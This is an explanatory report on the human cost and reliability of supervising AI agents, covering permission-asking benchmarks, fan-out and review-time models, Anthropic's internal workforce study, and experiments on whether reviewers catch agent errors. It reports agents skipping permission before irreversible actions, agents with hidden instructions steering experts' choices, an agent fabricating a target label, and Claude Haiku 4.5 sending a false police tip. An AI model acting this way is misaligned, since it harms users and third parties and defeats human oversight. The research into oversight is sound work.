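A person who isn't watching depends on the agent to recognise when to ask. Trinh and colleagues found that agents were poor at this in their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86% to 17%. Because the researchers designed the tasks so that an agent could hardly ever succeed without asking, the drop is larger than it would be in ordinary work.

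Trinh and colleagues scored questions on two measures. Recall is the share of problems the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. Their combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and uncovers 80% of the problems, but only 8% of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the database tasks, at 57.5%. After being rewarded for good questions, a much smaller model asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on.

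Agents also timed their questions poorly when Gulati and colleagues let them decide for themselves when to ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. By then, a correction to the goal would have lost most of its value.

Those models were from late 2025 and early 2026. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, ask for permission. Each model first judged proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file when the user had asked for a tidy-up. It then received some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten models asked less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks.

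The two settings differed in several ways, and the tasks never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The drop is still a serious warning about safety tests that only ask models what they would do. In their judgments, the models chose to go ahead less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is worrying for an agent that sends email.

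The models did far better with explicit rules. The three that Pochampally tested were 97–100% accurate when a written policy determined the right answer. A user can therefore get much more reliable behaviour by writing "ask me before paying anyone" than by trusting the agent to work out when to ask. But these tests were short, and Yue's agent also had an explicit rule until compaction removed it. For irreversible actions, the rule should be enforced by software that the agent can't override, leaving other actions to the agent's judgment.

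To show that agents can be trusted with more than that, researchers would need to test them on long, realistic tasks. They would plant moments in these tasks when asking a question is worth the interruption, along with near-identical moments when it isn't. Some runs would have to be long enough to trigger compaction. One group of agents would choose when to ask, and another would follow a fixed list of actions that need approval, with both limited to the same number of questions. Real users would answer, since asking prevents nothing if they approve by reflex. The researchers would then add up the losses from missed errors and from interruptions.

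If the agents that chose for themselves had clearly lower total costs, and kept that advantage when the developer released a new model, there would be a good case for letting them decide. If they did worse than the fixed list, users should keep the list. Measuring the risk of rare disasters would require a much larger test. An agent that asked before all 300 irreversible actions in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, and it would take about 3,000 such actions without a miss to lower that plausible rate to one in a thousand.

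## What supervision costs in human time

The rule for choosing which actions to review depends on c, the cost of a review. Ines's example used a made-up figure of $1. The real cost has five parts: reading what the agent has done or wants to do, deciding whether to accept it, switching between the agent and other work, waiting for the agent, and fixing the mistakes that get through.

Suppose Ines needs 40 minutes to move a trip by hand. With an agent, her average time per trip might look like this:

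| What Ines does | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|
| Reads the plan and the finished itinerary | 6 |
| Decides on three permission prompts | 2 |
| Gets back into her own work after each prompt | 6 |
| Waits for the agent | 4 |
| Repairs mistakes (an hour's work, on one trip in ten) | 6 |
| **Total** | **24** |

The agent saves her 16 minutes. If she halves her reading time and then has to repair one trip in five, the total rises to 27 minutes. The repairs come later and are easy to leave out, so anyone who timed only the first four activities would see an improvement from 18 minutes to 15.

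### Fan-out

In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted one person to operate several robots needed to know how many that person could handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based their answer on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its user ignores it. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the attention it needs each time the user returns to it. One robot therefore takes up IE ÷ (IE + NT) of the user's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

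fan-out = (NT + IE) ÷ IE = NT ÷ IE + 1

The same formula works for AI agents. If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7 of them. The formula adds one because six agents work while the person attends to the seventh. Attending to all seven takes 35 minutes, and by then the first needs attention again.

When agents run longer without help, one person can't necessarily supervise more of them, because their work may also take longer to review. If an agent runs for 30 minutes and its work takes 5 minutes to review, the fan-out, or the number of such agents one person can supervise, is 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7. If it runs for 10 hours and its work takes 2 hours to review, the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6, because the running time is 20 times as long but the review time is 24 times as long.

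| Time the agent runs alone | Attention it then needs | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 |
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 6 |
| 10 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 7 |
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 |
| 10 hours | 20 minutes | 31 |

Longer autonomy raises fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than the work. Olsen and Goodrich illustrated this problem with an imagined robot that can work alone for a long time once it has its instructions. The user must write those instructions in formal logic, which takes so long that the gain disappears. The biology team that debated how much detail to give its agents faced much the same choice.

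The formula gives an upper limit, and people usually manage less. Six agents that each need a two-hour review would take twelve hours to review, so a person could review only four in an eight-hour day. The attention each agent needs also rises with the number of agents. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divided this attention into four parts: finding out which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If supervising seven agents raises the attention each one needs from 5 minutes to 7, the person can keep only five at work.

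People also return to agents sooner than they need to. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots ran alone for much less time in actual use than they had when measured in advance. Users redirected robots early when they could see them heading for a dead end, and often didn't trust them to solve small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) added this to the model by separating how long a robot can run alone from how long its user thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older formulas overestimated fan-out. By the original formula, someone who checks an agent every 10 minutes when it could run alone for 30 can supervise three agents instead of seven.

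It is easier to tell when a robot needs help than when an AI agent does. The robots in Olsen and Wood's simulations stopped when they hit an obstacle, so their need for help was obvious. An agent that has misread a fare condition keeps working and produces a tidy itinerary, so its user may not know that it stopped doing useful work an hour ago.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed figures on what it is like to work with many agents come from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the company's agents produce. Four of its findings bear on supervision. The description of its methods below draws on Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) and a detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

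| Finding | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|
| By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked | Running time of interactive sessions that employees directed, including helper agents but not waits of more than 30 minutes, compared with an assumed 40-hour week per employee |
| Sessions were idle about 80% of the time | Share of the time elapsed in interactive sessions that Claude spent waiting for a person |
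| Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output | Output converted at 0.75 words per token (the unit in which models produce text) and read at 250 words a minute |
| "Meta-work", meaning the work of managing agents, rose from 10% to 22% | Share of interactive sessions, as judged by an automated classifier from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries |

The six-to-one ratio measures how long agents run and doesn't show how much attention their work received. Agents work at night and at weekends, so one or two per employee, running around the clock, would log 240 hours a week. Helper agents' hours count too, so an agent that starts five helpers for an hour adds several hours to the total.

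Reading time is a closer measure of the cost of supervision. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 300,000 words in half a working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) puts weekly reading time at 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal, policy and trust, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

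Reading time at 250 words a minute is a poor estimate of how long a proper review would take. Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, since much of it is probably progress notes and abandoned drafts. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and it leaves no time to check a calculation or consider whether a contract clause is acceptable. The estimate does show that Anthropic's engineers couldn't read all their agents' output even if they did nothing else.

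The 80% figure is the easiest to misread, because a session can be 80% idle for different reasons. Claude might work for six minutes and then wait 24 minutes while its user is at lunch. Or the user might have 30 such sessions open and spend one minute on each in turn. A six-minute run and a one-minute answer give a fan-out of seven, so that user would get just as much done with seven sessions, and the other 23 only make the queue longer.

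An idle agent is also a problem only if the work is urgent. If Ines's agent finishes comparing hotels at 11 pm and she reads the comparison at breakfast, the delay does no harm. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

A queue does become a problem when the user can't tell which agent to attend to first. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to small children who announce "I need my juice box opened" with as much alarm as a child who is bleeding. In Olsen and Wood's terms, the user takes longer to find out which agent needs help. Hochstein attributes the problem to agents not understanding well what their users are trying to do at that moment.

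The increase in meta-work suggests that supervision is becoming a job of its own. Meta-work includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, dates the rise to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Its 22% share of sessions doesn't show how much working time it takes, because a session may last a minute or a whole afternoon. Some meta-work also reduces later supervision. For example, an engineer might spend a day building an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency, then save an hour every week.

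Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between how often engineers later deleted or reverted code written by agents and code the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The total amount of repair may still have grown, because the number of code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. If 2 in every 100 changes need undoing, an engineer who goes from 100 changes to 510 has about ten to undo instead of two.

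All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, whose staff build the agents they use and work under unusual pressure to use them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an employee who described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Employees under that pressure may start agents whose output they don't much need, which would inflate both the idle time and the reading time. Anthropic also tripled in size within a year, and more colleagues mean more coordination with or without agents. The company has published totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders can't test other explanations.

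Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results too. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered an earlier Anthropic study, noted that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary. The finding that agents outwork their users six to one fits that portrayal. The finding that people can't keep up is less flattering, but it also helps sell products that ask people fewer questions.

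### What fewer prompts save

Those products reduce interruptions, according to their makers. Anthropic says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, where an automated check handles most approvals, than under the previous default. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's check blocks only about 4% of the actions it reviews.

Neither company reports how many minutes this saves, and a ninefold reduction in interruptions can save much less than eight-ninths of the user's time. A three-hour task with a prompt every two minutes would have 90 prompts, and the user might also spend 20 minutes on a review at the end. If each prompt takes a minute, including the time to get back into other work, a ninefold reduction in prompts cuts the user's total time from 110 minutes to 30. If each prompt takes only five seconds, the same reduction cuts it from about 28 minutes to 21.

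Most of the remaining time goes to the final review, which doesn't get shorter when the agent prompts the user less often. Having fewer prompts may even lengthen the review, because a user who answered 90 prompts has at least some idea of what the agent did.

Cursor's figures are also hard to compare with earlier blocking rates. Gomes and McPeak contrast users now facing an interruption in 7% of conversations with some business customers previously having about 40% of actions blocked. Because the first figure counts conversations rather than actions, a conversation with 50 actions and one interruption counts fully towards the 7%, although only 2% of its actions led to an interruption.

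Users chose their own mode, which weakens Anthropic's comparison just as it weakens the company's data on harm. The direction of both companies' results is easy to believe, since a check that approves routine actions will produce fewer prompts. How much human time it saves is still unknown.

People may also spend the saved time on more agent work. In an earlier survey of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. Respondents reported spending slightly less time on each type of task and producing much more. The extra work may well be worthwhile, but someone has to review it, so a person can save time on every task and still spend more of the week supervising.

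### What developers report about review time

Studies that don't depend on a vendor's usage data suggest that agents save time on writing code but not on reviewing it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, about six months apart, on six kinds of work. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only task that developers did not, on average, report as quicker. Still, 69% thought they spent less time overall, so the time saved on other tasks seems to have been greater than any extra time spent reviewing.

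The participants' comments show why review time is hard to interpret. One said AI had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. Another recalled being much more cautious and doing more fact-checking six months earlier. That person's reviews had become quicker, but perhaps only because they were less thorough.

Agents also produce more code than people can read closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. More than half had difficulty reviewing large changes, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20% said they kept or audited logs of what their agents had done.

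Some reviewers spend time checking the work of other people's agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, where volunteers and maintainers often check changes that other people propose. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over code written by people. The increase per change is small, but a project that also received three times as many changes would have more than three times as much reviewing to do.

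Reviewers also divide their time differently when AI wrote a proposed change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 people to rank eight review activities by how much time they took, for changes written by people and by AI. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower on average for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The researchers suggest that AI authorship mainly affects how reviewers become confident that a change is sound, rather than increasing every kind of effort equally. These rankings can't show whether the whole review took longer.

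*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) comes closest to a full account of the cost, because it asked engineers how many hours their coding agents had saved or lost them in the past week and what had lost them time. Of the 67 who gave a substantive answer about lost time, 49% described wrong or low-quality output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking. Some said that checking could take longer than the agent had saved. The hours question didn't include time spent on colleagues' AI-generated work, so if an agent saved its user an hour but took up two hours of a colleague's time, the user's answer would show only the hour saved.

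The study also asked about mental effort, which time alone doesn't measure. Among technical staff who used agents, 51% said agents had lowered their mental effort and 31% said agents had raised it.

These figures are opinions, rankings and counts of comments, so they can't be combined to estimate the minutes of supervision needed per hour of agent work. The opinions may also be inaccurate, since people who enjoy using an agent may underestimate how long they spend correcting it.

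They also come from software development and may be a poor guide to personal agents. A programmer can run tests before reading any code, while Ines has to check an itinerary by eye. Her tasks are also shorter, so setup time matters more. Ten minutes spent connecting accounts and explaining preferences is trivial before a week of programming, but it is a quarter of the time Ines needs to move a trip by hand. She has only one trip to move, so being able to supervise seven agents would make little difference to her. For web agents, Guo and colleagues asked users to rate the time saved but did not record it in minutes.

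### How to find out whether review keeps pace

The disagreement about time comes down to how quickly review time grows as agents do more. One way to express it is

review time = k × (agent's working time)ᵇ

where k depends on the task and the reviewer, and b is the quantity of interest. If b is 1, doubling the agent's work doubles the review, and longer runs don't raise fan-out. If b is 0.5, a run 100 times as long needs only 10 times as much review. In the invented pair of agents at the start, b is about 1.06, so the longer run slightly lowers the fan-out.

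The value of b probably varies with the kind of work. The Nuro engineer who runs several sessions at once also told Anthropic about an agent that ran from 10 pm to 5 am and left him three proposed code changes. His team gives agents like this tasks with a measurable score, so everyone can see whether the agent is making progress. Reviewing such work may take little longer after a seven-hour run than after a one-hour run. If an agent spent seven hours drafting contracts, the reviewer would have far more to read and no score to check.

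Data from deployed agents can't alone establish how much human time supervision takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which reveals little about ten-hour runs. Companies that sell agents have records of longer sessions, but if a log shows a 40-minute gap before the user replied, there is no way to tell from it whether the user was reading or doing something else.

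An experiment could measure this better by randomly assigning reviewers finished agent work of the same kind from runs of 30 minutes, two hours or eight hours, and recording how long they actively spend on it. Researchers would need to plant errors in the work and measure the share that reviewers catch, because reviewers can always finish faster by skimming. Unless that share stayed the same as the runs got longer, a low value of b would not mean that oversight keeps pace. The researchers would also have to track repairs for several months and add the time spent on them to the review time.

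*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of parallel coding agents, recorded how many tasks people finished per minute and how many agents they had running at once. Other studies could use these measures to cover people who supervise several agents.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 1,000 tasks, that is a difference of 96 reviews, or eight hours of work at five minutes each. An agent's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision it needs, and a buyer comparing two agents would learn more from the amount of review each requires to reach the target reliability.

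If experiments showed that b was well below 1 and catch rates held steady, people could supervise more work by letting agents run longer. If b was close to 1, they would have to review faster or check a smaller share of the work to supervise more. If b was above 1, they would do better to break long jobs into shorter ones and check each before starting the next.

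## Whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Whether supervision is worthwhile depends on the share of an agent's mistakes that people catch, and people usually don't know what share they catch. Three experiments from 2026 tested how well people review an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained planted defects. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants judged an agent's answers by reading its action trace. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran for Anthropic, 50 analysts worked with an agent that secretly favoured certain options.

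| Study | What people reviewed | Was there a right answer? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code the agent had just written for them | Yes | Whether they found and fixed a defect |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Answers the agent had found online | Mostly | Whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | The agent's advice during an analysis | No, both options were defensible | Whether they adopted the agent's preference |

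The trial with analysts can't show how often people catch an agent's mistakes, because following the agent was never a mistake in it. It measures how much the analysts deferred to the agent, which matters because a supervisor who adopts the agent's view no longer provides a second opinion.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues recruited 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used an agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up what a member owes after charges and refunds. Participants could not move on until their code passed an automatic check. The researchers warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

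Everyone had two tasks of each kind:

| The agent's code | The automatic check | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passed | Had nothing to fix |
| Silent defect | Passed | Fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%) |
| Visible failure | Failed, with a comment that exposed the problem | Readily identified the fault |

People's success with visible failures is unsurprising because they needed a passing check to continue. To notice silent defects, they had to suspect a problem on their own.

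Participants who missed a silent defect were usually confident in their work. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%). Confidence averaged 4.1 across all the silent-defect tasks. The paper gives no separate averages for correct code or visible failures, so it is unclear whether participants were any less confident in code with silent defects than in correct code.

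### Feeling vigilant, acting vigilant and finding the fault

In one of the tasks, the agent's code ignored refunds. If a gym member paid $50 and later got a $50 refund, the code would still show a total of $50 instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how vigilant a programmer feels, and a programmer can feel vigilant about this code and give it 5 out of 5. Behavioural oversight is what the programmer does to check the code, such as rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent to check its work, or testing what happens when a charge is cancelled. These checks could all miss the defect, because it affects only refunds. Effective oversight means finding the fault, which requires someone to read the code closely or test a refund, then realise that $50 is the wrong answer.

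They traced how far people got in the 71 tasks with silent defects:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which brings the total to 28.

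Nearly everyone did some checking. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people ran generic checks without considering what could go wrong with the particular program. In another five tasks, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. A company that counts how often its staff run tests or open files would therefore learn little about how many defects they catch.

Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had fixed a defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, while only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged two back-to-back classes into a single booking. Yet average confidence differed only slightly, at 4.5 for the refund task and 4.1 for the class task.

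People's ratings of how *thoroughly* they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. People who consistently rate themselves as more thorough than others do may not actually check more.

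Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that extra time went to fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers notice more.

The 39% average also depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, since the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across defects. They did not report how often people objected to correct code. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most programmers do at work. On the other hand, nothing was at stake, and one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more in a serious one.

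### Reading an agent's trace

People can test code that an agent writes, but when they ask it a question about the world, they often have only the answer and the trace to go on. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this situation using Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first was the hour-long trial with the pizza, the tuna recipes and the aquarium passes. Among completed attempts, people and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items added by the agent, but the cart had gained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct total.

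Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter formats in a second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification.

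The questions differed between formats, so some of that gap may come from harder questions. People's explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable even when one step contains an error. Ines, for example, could call her agent's process reasonable because it searched for Thursday flights, compared the fares and bought the cheapest.

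For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. The counts below are calculated from the averages the researchers published.

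| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught 54% of errors with both interfaces. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with it, although with only 12 participants that could be chance. They were also more confident overall, and the increase was largest when they accepted a wrong answer.

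The green ticks may help explain this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, and where the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface ticked it. A tick therefore repeated the agent's own account and made it look more official. One participant approved an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some benefit of the interface.

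These participants had a catch rate of 54%, far above the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among testers clicking through permission prompts. However, they had about five minutes per answer and nothing to do except judge it, and half the answers were wrong. Errors are probably much rarer in most everyday supervision.

### When the agent has a preference

Many of the decisions in an agent's work have no right answer to check them against. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

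Each analyst worked with Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. They then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. Four choices came up along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
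| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms the estimate covers | All members of the cooperative | Only those enrolled in the programme |
| How much each farm counts | Equally | In proportion to its production |

These choices can change the conclusion. If the programme persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, for example, yield per hectare could rise while yield per dollar spent stayed the same.

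A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

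The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation. This preference had an effect of about 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), so the trial doesn't establish that the agent could directly persuade analysts to adopt a recommendation.

The agent may have influenced the analysts' recommendations indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. Its preferences on those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this result as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. If, for example, all four choices push the estimated benefit below the level at which the cooperative would consider the programme worthwhile, an analyst who accepted them will recommend ending the programme without any further persuasion. A manager who reviews only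 the recommendation will find that it follows from the analysis.

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although they remembered most of their decisions accurately. The trial doesn't show which analysts had weighed the arguments and found them convincing and which just went along, since either group could repeat them.

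Deferring to the agent may even have been sensible, since someone whose agent has just prevented a coding error has a reason to trust its output on crop yields. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Analysts with an agent also finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90.

The harm is easier to see across many analysts than in any one report. If 100 analysts work separately with the same model and it favours the same option each time, about 86 might choose that option. A reader would probably take this as strong agreement among independent experts, when much of the agreement came from the model.

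One weakness is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. Such a choice is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points. The late registration matters more for the recommendation, where a different reasonable analysis might have changed whether the result was statistically significant.

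In a separate experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the three advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. In the financial decisions, these two shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 87% of participants called one of them helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The advisers only gave advice, and their users weren't experts, but the experiment makes it harder to assume that people would resist an agent's mistaken preference.

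### A false tip to the police

A catch rate also doesn't measure how long it takes to catch an error. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) covered the case.

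Anthropic described this and other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It considered their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The two months include the time taken to both discover and report the tip, so the delay doesn't show how quickly anyone noticed. The delay is still a worrying sign for personal agents, because Anthropic has staff whose job is to study what its models do, while Ines might never find out that her agent had sent a false message to a stranger.

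An ordinary catch rate would count an error as caught whether detection took two seconds or two months. For actions that affect other people, researchers should also record how many errors a reviewer catches before they cause harm. If detectives had spent a week on the tip, that time would have been lost even if someone later discovered its source.

### Whether expertise helps

Knowing the programming language helped people find defects in code. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so delegating work to them may teach people little about checking it.

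Experts may also finish less. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour with an agent to predict which employees would leave a company. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a substitute for that record. For example, it might label people who attend few meetings as leavers, then use meeting attendance to predict who leaves. The resulting model appears about 90% accurate because it is predicting a label based on the same attendance data.

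Eleven of the 15 trained models that participants submitted had this flaw. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, so their notebooks were less complete. The original assessment allowed several days, so the half-hour limit probably made the trade-off between completeness and validity look worse than it would be at work. Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses to test in larger studies.

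Expertise seems to do less to stop people from deferring to an agent's preferences. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced deference in Anthropic's trial. But all 50 participants were specialists, so the trial couldn't compare them with novices.

Older research found similar problems. An article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another experiment, researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The altered prices influenced experienced estate agents' judgments as much as students', but most of the estate agents denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

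Professionals can be more accurate with an agent than without one even if they never correct its mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails. Analysts who used it were 77% more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. These gains don't show that the analysts caught the agent's mistakes.

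The evidence therefore suggests that expertise helps people catch faults that someone can test for. Mitchell and colleagues warn that heavy use of agents may erode this expertise.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most reliable remedy is an automatic check that makes hidden defects visible. A test that charged $50 and then refunded it would have flagged the faulty code, whoever was reviewing it. For Ines, software could compare each flight's landing time with her calendar and warn her if she would land less than two hours before a meeting. But somebody has to think of the test first. Some participants asked the agent to write the tests, which saves effort but doesn't ensure that the tests cover what the agent overlooked.

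Seeing an agent fail helps people less in catching silent errors, which produce no warning. Dissanayake and colleagues expected people who had just seen the agent fail to check its next piece of work more carefully. People fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

The researchers interpret this as alertness that fades quickly, but that doesn't fully explain why the rate fell to 9%. People who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects, so if alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. One correct result might have reassured people more than the earlier failure had alarmed them. But the group with a task in between had only six people, so chance could account for much of the drop.

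Feedback on missed errors looks more promising. After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round, more of their checks targeted the requirements of the task, and they were better at recognising a defect when they saw one, though they did not check more often and their confidence hardly changed.

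The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice might have produced the same improvement. Some people also became suspicious for reasons that wouldn't apply at work. One said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Still, a company could try feedback fairly easily, as long as it plants errors or finds out later which ones its staff missed.

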